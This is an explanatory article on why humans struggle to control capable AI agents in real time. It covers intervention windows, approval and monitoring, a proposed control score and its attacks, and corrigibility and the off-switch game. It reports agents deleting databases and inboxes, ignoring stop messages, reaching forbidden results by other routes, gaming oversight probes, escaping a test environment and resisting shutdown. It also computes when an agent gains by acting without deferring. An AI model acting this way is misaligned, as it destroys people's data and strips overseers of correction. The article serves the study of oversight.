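# Obstacles to real-time human control of capable autonomous agents

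## What it takes to control an agent while it is acting

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out its own actions. Agents in commercial use write and run code, operate other software, send messages and spend money, and some work for hours between human instructions. Real-time control is a person's ability to notice what an agent is doing and change or stop it before the consequences become final. This often requires more than the authority to intervene and a button to do so, which the person in charge usually has.

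### Agents, tool calls and operators

A language model on its own only produces text. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) attribute its ability to act to two other parts. One is the harness, the software around the model that manages its memory, permissions and available tools. The other is the environment, such as a live database, where its outputs have effects. A tool call is a single action that the agent takes on the world through software, such as sending a message or deleting a file.

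Zhu and Cai also distinguish between the people involved. A delegator sets the goal and grants the authority. An operator approves, monitors or takes over on the delegator's behalf. Other people are affected by the results without having delegated or operated anything.

Suppose a company wants to move the records of its 200,000 customers to a new system overnight. At 11 p.m. the head of IT tells an agent to copy the records across, delete the old copies and email the customers about the move. An on-call engineer is the operator. The agent works out the steps itself and will make about 1,200 tool calls. Nearly all of them are harmless, but the commands that delete the old copies and send the emails are hard or impossible to undo.

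Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported that in April 2026 a coding agent on a routine task tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting the database of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses, and then its backups. The agent did not request confirmation first. The outage lasted more than thirty hours. Two days after the incident, the founder, Jer Crane, confirmed that the firm had its data back.

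### Four conditions for being in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count. By this definition, the company can control the move without directing any of the agent's tool calls. To have this control, it must meet four conditions.

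A company must be able to set an agent's goals and revise them when circumstances change. If a lawyer calls at midnight to say that certain records must not be moved, the company needs a way to change what the agent is trying to do.

Control also needs a working loop, which Chin and colleagues break into sensing, decision-making and intervention, repeated until the goal is met. The engineer reads the log, judges whether the copy looks right, and intervenes or leaves the agent alone. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. A dashboard that refreshes every ten minutes can give the engineer an accurate but outdated picture, and a sound decision has no effect if the stop command never reaches the agent.

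A controller also needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances it must counter, a principle the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Chin and colleagues explain it with a thermostat. A heating system too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a powerful one that measures the temperature only once a year, which they call a lack of temporal variety. They count only the responses a system will make in practice, not all those it could make. An engineer who can only let the agent carry on or stop everything lacks the variety to deal with a garbled surname field in one region's records.

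Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 publicly documented incidents involving deployed AI systems and found that people could easily hand over authority but had almost no means of limiting it afterwards. The limits that did exist usually removed the whole capability.

The last condition is that sub-goals serve the main goal. Chin and colleagues consider two goals aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other. An agent that has set itself the sub-goal of clearing the old system by six o'clock may pursue it at the expense of the main goal, which was to lose nobody's records. Tighter rules on the agent would help, but they would also reduce the range of problems it can deal with by itself, leaving more for the engineer to handle.

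### The timing condition

Each pass through the control loop takes time, and the agent does not wait. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out a possible sequence for an intervention: detect, understand, decide, intervene. The activities can overlap, and an automatic limit can act before anyone understands the problem. For a person who does have to go through all of them, control requires that

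*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(take effect) < *W*

where *W* is the intervention window, the time between the first visible sign of a problem and the moment when nobody can prevent it any longer.

Chemical plants and refineries have for years used a similar quantity called process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, an entry from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it, following the safety standard IEC 61508-2, as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. This period starts at the failure, whereas the intervention window opens only when the failure shows, so a fault that stays hidden for an hour uses up an hour of process safety time before the operator can respond. Engineers also leave a margin, and the usual rule of thumb, according to Dearden (2022) in *Specifying SIF Response Time*,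 is that a safety function should respond in less than half the process safety time.

Some modest, invented figures illustrate the inequality for the overnight move. At 2:00 a.m. the log shows 188,000 records in the new system and 200,000 in the old one. The agent treats the copy as complete and will send the delete command in 90 seconds. The engineer, who is also watching other screens, takes 60 seconds to notice the mismatch, 120 seconds to establish that the missing 12,000 records are not duplicates, and 30 seconds to decide to stop the agent. The stop takes another 10 seconds to take effect. The total is 220 seconds, which is 130 seconds too long. If the engineer and the stop were both twice as fast, the total would still be 110 seconds.

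If the harness holds the delete command until the engineer approves it, the same 220 seconds are ample, because the old copies stay in place while the engineer looks. The engineer then has until eight o'clock, when staff arrive and need a working system.

| How the deletion runs | Window | Engineer's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched as it happens | 90 seconds | 220 seconds | The old copies are gone 130 seconds before the stop takes effect |
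| Approved in advance | 6 hours | 220 seconds | The engineer refuses and the copies survive |
| Watched, but recoverable for 48 hours | 48 hours and 90 seconds | 220 seconds | The stop comes too late, but the engineer restores the copies |

The last row has a precedent. Deleting a storage volume through the programming interface of the cloud provider Railway used to be immediate and final. After an AI agent deleted a production database with an access token it had found on a developer's machine, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volumes deleted this way would stay recoverable for 48 hours. The change gave people more time to intervene without requiring them to be more vigilant.

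Requiring review before the dangerous step has a comparable effect. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers an agent that writes software and will be taken down if its overseers catch it scheming. Taking it down after it has caused harm doesn't prevent that harm, so the proposed regime requires all code to pass review before it is let through. Some problems will still surface later, and the plan then is to quarantine the agent's work by tracing everything it has contributed since its last clean baseline, removing it and checking it again.

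Real response times vary, and *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) works out what that does to the odds. Assume that harm arrives after 50 seconds on average and detection after 10, both at random and independently of each other. If the response is instantaneous, it prevents the harm in 83% of cases. If it takes 30 seconds, the figure falls to 46%. The formula behind these numbers is

*P* = γ/(α + γ) × e^(−α*m*)

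with α the rate at which harm arrives (0.02 per second), γ the rate of detection (0.10 per second) and *m* the delay between detection and an effective response. Even perfect, instant detection would raise the 46% only to 55%, since the 30 seconds remain. The model assumes that every completed response works, which flatters the defender.

Delay can also be measured in steps. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for systems that detect misbehaving agents, counts the steps between an agent's first wrong action and the alarm. If the agent in the example makes a tool call every three seconds, it makes 30 calls in the 90-second window, and any of them may depend on the mistake.

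Wang and colleagues classed 60 of their 695 incidents as cases where a failure was visible but left no meaningful opportunity to stop it. Of those 60, 54 involved systems working with high autonomy. The data cover only failures that reached the public record, so they can't be used to calculate a rate for agents in general.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can approve each step before it happens, watch the agent as it acts and stop it if necessary, or review its work afterwards. The first two are usually called "human in the loop" and "human on the loop".

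Approving every step gives the most protection in theory. In the example, approving 1,200 tool calls at 20 seconds each would take the engineer six hours and forty minutes of the night, leaving little reason to use an agent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, regard this limit as structural because continuous intervention defeats the autonomy the agent was deployed to provide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that approving each action becomes impossible as agents' tasks grow longer. It recommends human decisions at points chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

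An agent need not stop all its work while one action awaits approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that the harness trace which planned actions depend on the pending one and let the others proceed. For example, the agent could keep drafting customer emails while a deletion awaits approval.

Watching takes less of the operator's time, but the timing inequality still applies. Assigning someone to watch is not enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what overseers need to act: permission, skill, willingness, a correct picture of the situation, and coordination with anyone who shares the job. An intervention that addresses the risk must also be available.

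Reviewing the run afterwards can reveal that 12,000 records are missing, start a recovery if backups exist and improve the instructions for the next run, but it comes too late to prevent this night's loss. Baum and colleagues emphasize the work before and after a run. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of a supervisor's five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to sustain, so they would move effort into planning and teaching. Before eleven o'clock, the company would write down what the agent may do, what it must never do and when it must call the engineer, though such rules still depend on someone foreseeing the problem.

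### Stopping and correcting

An engineer can stop an agent without its cooperation by ending its process or withdrawing its database access, so that no further call goes through.

A person who corrects an agent mid-task depends on the agent to apply the correction. An instruction such as "Leave the disputed accounts where they are and move the rest" is useful only if the agent takes in the message while it is working, puts it ahead of its existing plan, identifies the later steps it affects, revises those steps and continues with the others. The agent can fail at any of these points and still reply that it has understood.

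Typing "stop" into a chat window therefore counts as a correction. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions, whereas a true boundary would hold regardless of them. In one of their cases, an agent began deleting emails in bulk from the inbox of a director of alignment research at Meta. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she got to her computer and ended the process there. By then, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

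Stopping an agent halfway through moving customers to a new system may leave some customers in the new system, some in the old and some in both, and it does not undo emails the agent has already sent. An operator who wants the task finished therefore has good reason to correct the agent instead.

Corrections can also do damage. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) examines automatic interventions in the middle of a run, which rescue some failing runs but spoil some that would have succeeded. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without help, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of good runs that it spoils. Intervention raises the overall success rate only if *pr* exceeds (1 − *p*)*d*, or equivalently if *p* exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*). With a rescue rate of 30% and a spoiling rate of 10%, intervention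 helps overall only if more than a quarter of runs would otherwise fail. A human operator's rates may well differ, but the same trade-off applies to anyone who interrupts work without being sure that it is going wrong.

### Meaningful human control

An engineer who approves the deletion at 2:03 without reading the log has satisfied the timing inequality but has not controlled the agent. The debate on autonomous weapons produced a stricter standard, called meaningful human control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observe that a person can be "in the loop" and still lack the information or the options to influence what matters. They give two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

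The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different. If the company has a duty to preserve one customer's records for a court case, an agent that tracks this reason leaves those records alone, even when its instruction to delete "the old copies" covers them. A system can produce good results without tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that successfully told wolves from huskies, but someone later discovered that it was relying on snow in the background.

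The second condition, tracing, is that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. For AI agents, Baum and colleagues say that this person must understand what the system can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition for meaningful human control requires the operator to be watching. The relevant reasons may be those of a designer or a legislator, so an agent could in principle be under such control while nobody monitors it, and constant monitoring would not guarantee that control. Meeting the standard doesn't make a system good either, since the reasons it tracks may be bad. Real-time control is narrower, and it becomes urgent when tracking fails during a run and somebody has to intervene.

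### Five obstacles and three views

Five obstacles stand in that person's way.

- **Time and attention:** the agent takes more steps, and takes them faster, than a person can follow.
- **Equivalence among actions:** many different actions produce the same outcome, so forbidding one may leave the outcome within reach.
- **Belief resistance:** the agent may keep acting on its own assessment when the operator tells it that the assessment is wrong.
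- **Commitment:** some steps bind the future, because undoing them is impossible, costly or up to someone else.
- **Diffusion of responsibility:** when several people could intervene, each of them feels less obliged to do it.

There are three broad views on how to deal with these obstacles. One is that engineers can measure and maintain control through better limits, monitoring and means of recovery. Another is that control depends mainly on corrigibility, the agent's own disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or working around them. The third is that people cannot control highly capable agents in real time at all, which leaves only the decisions made before the agent starts, including whether to start it.

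## The view that control can be measured and maintained by engineering

An operator's control over an agent can weaken during a run without anyone noticing. At eleven o'clock the agent moving the customer records understands the task, follows corrections and has done nothing it cannot undo. By three it may have deleted half the old copies and be following a plan that the engineer last read two hours ago. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) treats control as a quantity that rises and falls and that engineers can track. The paper sets out a governance framework for military AI agents, though Sahoo expects related problems in any agent that interprets instructions, replans and uses tools. Under this framework, a commander would ask how good human control of a system is right now and whether that is enough for the job, instead of asking whether the system is under meaningful human control.

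The main reason to measure control during a run is that earlier tests go out of date. Sahoo imagines an agent that scores 0.95 for responsiveness to corrections before deployment but falls to 0.4 after hours of working with contaminated data. Nobody would know about the drop without measuring again.

Measurement could also ease the timing problem. Suppose that at 1:30 the engineer tells the agent to leave the disputed accounts alone, and the agent agrees but carries on almost as before. Software that detects the failed correction could revoke the agent's permission to delete at 1:31. When the agent decides at 2:00 that the copy is complete, its delete command would fail, so the engineer's 220-second response time would no longer matter.

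### Requests and enforcement

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, reach a similar view by considering the limits of alignment, the training that makes a model behave as people want. Alignment shapes what a system does by default. They define controllability as whether people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain the system while it runs, without making it less useful the rest of the time. They ask for five properties: control signals take priority over the task, a stop takes effect in time, the surrounding software enforces the stop, the stop stays in force over a long run, and a log records what happened.

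Li and colleagues built ControlBench to test current agents on 900 risky tasks in six categories, such as gathering information about internal systems or evading a company's policies. Each task pairs an objective with a restriction, and the agent fails if it materially advances the restricted behaviour. An agent running GPT-5.2 on the open-source framework OpenClaw failed 63% of the time. It failed 58% of the time with publicly available safety add-ons and 59% with an automated system for selecting skills. Even this small improvement is uncertain, because the unprotected agent had 900 seconds and up to eight retries, while the protected ones had 600 seconds and up to five. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction, added cautionary language and kept working towards the forbidden result by another route.

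This is good evidence against safeguards that only advise an agent. It is much weaker evidence against safeguards that bind the agent, since none of the three set-ups had a stop the agent could not get around, and Li and colleagues describe their own architecture as a design target. In the benchmark, the restriction also arrives in the same prompt as the task, and the candidate tasks came from jailbreak techniques, which disguise harmful requests. Some agents may therefore have failed to recognize a harmful task rather than resisted an operator.

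Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, distinguishes more clearly between asking agents to stop and forcing them to. Agents were partway through a routine server check when they received a message to halt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried on in all 40 runs, including 20 in which they acknowledged the message. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs. Munirathinam then had the harness end the run whenever the halt message appeared. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% when the agents were only asked to stop.

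These models are old, and newer ones may respond better to requests. The 120 out of 120 result should carry over, because the harness runs the loop and doesn't depend on the model's compliance, but that design also makes the result close to guaranteed. It is harder to know when to restrict an agent, and how much, which Sahoo's score is meant to address.

### Six failures and their measurements

Sahoo traces six failures to six capabilities that make agents useful. The third column of the table applies them to the overnight move.

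| Failure | Capability behind it | In the overnight move | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | Interpreting goals | The agent takes "old copies" to include the backups | Match between the intended meaning of instructions and the agent's reading |
| Correction absorption | Planning | The agent accepts a correction, replans and moves the disputed accounts anyway | How much of the requested change happens, relative to a target |
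| Belief resistance | Modelling the world | The engineer says records are missing, and the agent trusts its own count | Gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's |
| Commitment irreversibility | Using tools | Each deletion leaves less to go back to | Share of a budget for irreversible steps still unspent |
| State divergence | Working for long periods | The engineer's picture of the job is two hours old | Time since agent and operator last compared notes |
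| Cascade severance | Coordinating with other agents | Several agents treat each other's odd behaviour as a threat and stop responding | Share of agents that respond and behave as ordered |

A company can't simply remove the capability behind a failure, because the agent also needs it for ordinary work. An agent that couldn't replan would be unable to absorb a correction by planning around it, but it would also get stuck when it reached a locked table.

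These measurements omit two of the five obstacles to real-time control. One is diffusion of responsibility, which Sahoo handles by giving each duty to a named institution: developers build the safeguards, procurement agencies verify them, commanders maintain them in operation, regulators audit them, and international bodies receive anonymized incident reports. The other is equivalence among actions. No component measures whether an agent can reach a forbidden result by a different route, although the agents in ControlBench did so.

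### Why the score is a minimum

Each measurement runs from 0, for no control in that respect, to 1, for full control. The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

CQS = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆)

An average would let strong components hide a weak one. Suppose the agent scores 0.95 on five components and 0.20 on its response to corrections. The average is 0.825, which counts as normal operation on Sahoo's scale, but the minimum is 0.20, which would suspend nearly everything the agent does. When the engineer needs to correct the agent, a recent exchange of information between them does not make up for its poor response to corrections.

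A single measurement that is too low by mistake can make the minimum too low as well. Suppose an agent is under good control, but each of the six measurements has an independent 10% chance of falling below 0.8 by mistake. The chance that at least one does so, causing a false alarm, is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%.

Taking the minimum also assumes that equal scores indicate equal danger. A synchronization score of 0.5 means that half the permitted time between checkpoints has passed, which may be ordinary, while a correction score of 0.5 means that the agent makes half the change it should.

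Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, add risks together instead. They estimate three kinds of risk that a single action doesn't reveal: drift in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups of people, and harmful patterns across several actions. An action may go ahead only if the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds the sum of these risks by a margin. Several moderate risks can therefore block an agent that would pass a minimum rule. They also extrapolate the trend in their index to predict when the agent will cross a limit, which could let people intervene earlier. Like Sahoo, they leave quantitative testing for later.

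### Five levels of response

The score determines how much the agent may do.

| Score | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operations | The agent continues under routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | More frequent checkpoints, more test commands, active review of the dashboard |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Reversible actions only, with a checkpoint before each new sequence |
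| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | The agent holds its position and needs authorization for each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | The agent returns to base, stays put or powers down |

These levels give the operator some of the requisite variety that a stop button alone lacks. An engineer with doubts about the overnight move could let the copying continue while blocking deletions and emails. Sahoo insists that software outside the agent enforce the restrictions by removing tools, so that the agent cannot reason its way past them. Munirathinam's results support that choice.

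A restriction must also stop actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that gets approval for an order and queues it. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. In Shajari's scheme, every approval carries the version number of the authority it was granted under. That number changes whenever the authority does, so software can reject the outdated order at the point of execution. Shajari tested this only in trading, with a simulated broker. In the overnight move, the same mechanism would stop a delete command approved at 1:59 if the agent lost its permission to delete at 2:00.

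### Eight drones and five readings

Sahoo illustrates the framework with a formation of eight drones, whose score falls from 0.92 to 0.64 and then 0.58, before rising to 0.71 and 0.86. The formulas narrow down which component could be the lowest at each point and therefore set the score.

| Score | Level | Binding component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | Normal operations | All six stand at 0.92 or higher |
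| 0.64 | Elevated monitoring | One that can recover, such as the response to corrections |
| 0.58 | Restricted autonomy | Again one that can recover |
| 0.71 | Elevated monitoring | Irreversibility, with 29% of the budget spent |
| 0.86 | Normal operations | Irreversibility must have risen to at least 0.86 |

The two lowest readings can't come from the irreversibility budget, because spending is never reversed and the budget score is still 0.71 afterwards. They can't come from the formation's coherence either, because that component is a fraction of at most eight drones, and no such fraction rounds to 0.64 or 0.58.

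The scenario partly works as a demonstration, because the drones lose some of their freedom when control deteriorates and regain it when the score improves. A score of 0.58 limits them to reversible actions and triggers a mandatory review after the incident. Under an on/off standard, the only options would have been to ground the formation or ignore the problem.

The last step is harder to accept, because nothing the drones do can raise the irreversibility score, which is one minus the share of the budget used. The score can rise from 0.71 to 0.86 only if the commander slightly more than doubles the budget, so that the amount already used, 29% of the old budget, is at most 14% of the new one. Sahoo's rules do let commanders replenish the budget. But the score then returns to normal because someone has permitted more irreversible action, while every irreversible step already taken still stands.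 Anyone reading 0.86 on the dashboard would reasonably think that the situation had improved.

The correction score has a similar weakness. It is the share of the requested change in behaviour that the operator obtained, divided by a target, and the scenario seems to use different targets at different times. Targets can reasonably vary with the size of the correction. Sahoo's certification rules require at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones. But if an operator obtains 54% of a requested change, the score is 0.60 against the stricter target and 0.90 against the looser one. The first score is at the bottom of the range for elevated monitoring, and the second is well within normal operations. A dashboard would need to show the target next to the score, or a commander could mistake a change of target for a change in the drones' behaviour.

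The response levels also conflict with the budget. In principle, an agent may spend its whole budget before it has to pause and ask for authorization. But once it has spent more than 40%, the irreversibility score drops below 0.6, pulling the overall score down with it, and the agent is limited to reversible actions. It can use the rest of the budget only through a single large step. The dashboard doesn't warn of a low budget until 0.3, long after the restriction has begun. Rescaling the component would fix this. None of these problems invalidates the idea of a score, but a trial run on real data would probably have exposed them.

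### What a good score would prove

Sahoo reports no experiment. The cut-offs at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 are proposals. Sahoo says the six measurements need calibration and suggests starting with existing test suites for agents. Until someone calibrates them, a score of 0.85 has no known relation to the chance that an order to stop will succeed.

At least one of the components can clearly be measured in tests. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a benchmark of agents that navigate websites, changes the user's instructions partway through a task and counts the share of runs that satisfy the new instructions within a given number of further actions. This measures both whether a correction works and how quickly. However, the benchmark's designers know the right final state in advance and can check for it automatically. In a live operation, an engineer correcting an agent would have to specify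 how much its behaviour should change before software could measure how much of the change had happened.

For live use, Sahoo proposes control probes, which are small, harmless commands that test whether the agent still responds. In the overnight move, the engineer might ask the agent to report its progress every two minutes instead of every five. Sahoo wants probes to look exactly like ordinary commands, so that an agent can't obey them while resisting the corrections that matter. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of threats to agents, lists such selective behaviour among the ways agents may get around oversight.

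A second problem with probes is that even an agent that isn't gaming them may obey in one situation and not in another. In Munirathinam's experiments, GPT-4o-mini always withdrew when a server's login message prohibited automated access, but never stopped when the order came in the middle of its task. A probe that doesn't require the agent to give anything up may therefore be a poor guide to whether it would obey an order to abandon work it has nearly finished.

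The belief component also misses errors that the operator and agent share, because it compares the agent's confidence with the operator's and not with the facts. At 2:00 a.m. the agent is sure that the copy is complete. If the engineer hasn't checked the log and is equally sure, the component scores 1.0 even though 12,000 records are missing. A high score can show that the operator and agent agree, but somebody still has to check the records to find out whether the copy is complete.

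### The work of keeping the score up

The framework requires a lot of work from the operator, who has to watch six measurements, attend checkpoints, issue probes, state how confident they are in each key assessment and set the budget.

The synchronization formula can be used to estimate the engineer's workload. The synchronization component starts at 1 after each checkpoint and falls steadily to 0 at the maximum permitted interval. If the company sets that maximum at one hour, an invented but reasonable figure, the component falls below 0.8 after 12 minutes and below 0.6 after 24. Keeping the agent at the normal level from 11 p.m. to 8 a.m. would require a checkpoint every 12 minutes, or 45 in total. At three minutes each, they would take the engineer two and a quarter hours even if nothing went wrong.

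An overloaded engineer could also fall further and further behind. Missing a checkpoint lowers the score, and the prescribed response to a moderately low score is to add more checkpoints and probes, which the engineer is even less likely to manage. The survey of agent threats describes a related problem, oversight degradation, in which too many alerts and approval requests overwhelm the people or software doing the monitoring. An attacker can cause this deliberately, but a badly tuned dashboard could also cause it by accident.

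Sahoo accepts that the cumulative load needs testing against research on human performance, and suggests that AI systems could take over routine monitoring. That would reduce the hours people spend monitoring, but it would also add another system whose reliability someone has to establish. Marín and Chaudhary call this the recursive problem of governing the governor. Still, checking whether a scheduled summary has arrived is much simpler than moving a customer database, and a simple program that only makes that check is easier to trust than the agent it watches.

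### Lowering the score on purpose

If an agent loses its freedom to act when its score is low, an enemy who can lower the score can disable the agent without attacking it. Sahoo calls this denial of governance and describes three forms. An attacker can feed in anomalous data to lower one of the measurements. The attacker can also fake evidence that a sensor has been compromised, so that the operator discards accurate information in a belief reset, the procedure for clearing an agent's contaminated beliefs. Finally, the attacker can fake signs of misbehaviour in some drones, which can lead the system to isolate working drones and break up the formation.

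The minimum rule makes the attacker's job easier because the attacker has to lower only one of the six measurements, and the other five can't make up for it.

Sahoo proposes defending against such attacks by varying the thresholds at random within approved ranges, keeping their exact values secret and including the attacks in the tests that a system must pass before deployment. The last defence seems the most useful. Secret or shifting thresholds hinder an attacker who wants to stay just above a limit, but one who wants to trigger the restrictions can push the measurement as low as possible without knowing where the limit is.

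Marín and Chaudhary's framework shows how hard it is to defend against both falsely high and falsely low readings of control. Their automatic controller may stop the agent or tighten its limits, but never loosen them, because an attacker might otherwise trick the system into granting more freedom. The same rule would make a successful denial attack last until someone outside the controller lifted the restriction. A designer could instead require a second source to confirm any low reading before the restriction applies, but a truly uncontrolled agent would keep running in the meantime.

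How much this matters depends on what happens when the agent stops. If somebody forces the company's agent into a safe state at 3 a.m., the move is late and some customers can't log in until the engineer fixes it. If an attacker does the same to eight drones during an operation, the effect may be the same as shooting them down. The framework was written for cases like the drones, where its fail-safe is weakest, and it may be better suited to cases like the company's agent.

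### What a field trial would have to show

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied operator workload during a US military research exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One commander at a time directed a swarm of ground robots and drones through a virtual-reality display, while the researchers continuously estimated the commander's workload from its cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical parts. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates showed overload, and the commanders completed their missions.

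That result is encouraging, but it comes from two trained commanders, who mostly gave orders to groups of robots and let the software assign individual machines. The robots carried out set tactics. They didn't reinterpret their orders or argue from their own evidence, so the trial couldn't measure how much effort it takes a person to catch an agent doing so.

A trial of Sahoo's score would need the same kind of workload measurement and an independent test of control. The organizers could have the operator issue, at random moments, an order that matters, such as an abort, and record whether it took effect in time. If orders succeed about as often when the score is 0.5 as when it is 0.9, the score is useless as a measure of control. The score would also have to fall early enough before control was lost for a restriction to help. Baum and colleagues doubt that watching for overall patterns can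 give such early warning in general, because some harms form a recognizable pattern only after they have happened.

Because interventions can also spoil good runs, the trial should compare complete missions with and without the score. In some missions, one team should try to push the score down and another should try to keep it up while the agent misbehaves. To be 95% confident that orders fail less than 1% of the time, the organizers would need about 300 independent attempts with no failures, and a separate set of attempts for each kind of mission where they wanted the same assurance.

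The score should also have to outperform a simpler safeguard, such as holding the delete command for approval, which needs no dashboard, probes or budget. A running measure of control is worth the effort mainly in jobs where nobody can say in advance which commands to hold.

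## The view that control depends on the agent's willingness to be corrected

Requiring human approval before an agent runs a delete command protects a company's customer records only if the agent has no other way to destroy them. The company's engineers can block the ways they think of, but an agent that plans better than they do may find others. Some researchers therefore expect limits, monitors and stop buttons to fail against a sufficiently capable agent unless it accepts correction.

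*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an incident that supports part of this argument. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the test environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, so external controls worked there after failing in the test environment.

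### Why an agent would avoid shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion of corrigibility in *Corrigibility* (2015) and argued that rational agents have a default incentive to resist correction. Even an agent with no fear of death has this incentive. If its goal is to move 200,000 records, it can't move them after someone switches it off, so a plan that keeps it running usually serves the goal better than one that doesn't. The same is true of most other goals.

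*Corrigibility* sets four requirements for an agent. It must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve people's ability to correct it, including when it creates other agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where three of the paper's four authors worked, acknowledged in *New paper* (2014) that no proposal had yet met all the requirements, even for a simple shutdown button.

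*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) explains why an agent that only maximizes expected reward can keep running when it should be shut down. The agent earns zero reward after shutdown, but it still earns a little in some states that are catastrophic for people, because its designers failed to score the harm. In those states, it earns more by continuing. Raising the reward for shutdown enough to change this would give the agent a reason to bring about its own shutdown.

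Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have argued that training an agent to stop on request does not determine its goals in situations it has never met. If every goal that fits the training is equally likely, and a new situation offers many ways of carrying on but only one way of stopping, most of those goals will favour carrying on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because current models generalise from their training to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

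Thorstad also points out that agents can have several goals. An agent that values doing what people ask may lose more by resisting shutdown than by accepting it. The argument from goals therefore shows that agents have a reason to avoid shutdown, but not that this reason will outweigh their other reasons.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what could give an agent a reason to keep its off switch working. Their answer is uncertainty about what people want. In their model, the agent's aim is to do what is best for a person, but it doesn't know whether the action it is considering has a positive or negative value for that person. It has three options:

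- It can act immediately, and the person gets the value of the action, good or bad.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer by announcing the action and waiting. The person then either allows the action or switches the agent off, which is again worth 0.

A perfect judge allows every good action and vetoes every bad one, so deferring to such a judge can never be worse than the other options.

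Suppose the agent in the overnight move is about to delete the old copies. Deleting them is worth +10 if the new copy is complete and −10 if it isn't, and the agent is 60% confident that it is.

Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Defer to a perfect judge: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The difference of 4 is the expected loss that the engineer's veto prevents.

Now suppose the agent is 99% confident and the engineer makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, whether or not the copy is complete.

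Act: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8

Defer: 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 + 0.01 × 0.05 × (−10) = 9.4

The agent does better by its own standards if it deletes the copies without asking, because the engineer would block good deletions far more often than bad ones.

| Agent's confidence | Act | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
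| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Suppose an action gains 10 if it is good and loses 10 if it is bad. If the agent gives the action a probability *p* of being good, and the person misjudges it with probability *e*, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) on average and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*). The agent therefore has a reason to defer only while *e* < 1 − *p*, that is, while it expects the person to be wrong less often than the agent itself.

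This makes overconfidence dangerous. If the agent is 99% confident but right only 90% of the time, deferring to the same engineer is worth 8.5 and acting is worth only 8, but the agent still acts because it relies on the 99% figure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers about overconfidence, and also that an agent with too little confidence will be ineffective.

An agent has more reason to defer when a mistake would do much more harm than a correct action would do good. If losing the records counts as a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, an agent that is 99% confident should expect −0.1 from acting and about 8.9 from deferring to the engineer. It would have to be about 99.95% confident for acting to be the better choice. However, the larger loss leads the agent to protect the records only if it recognizes how much harm the deletion could do.

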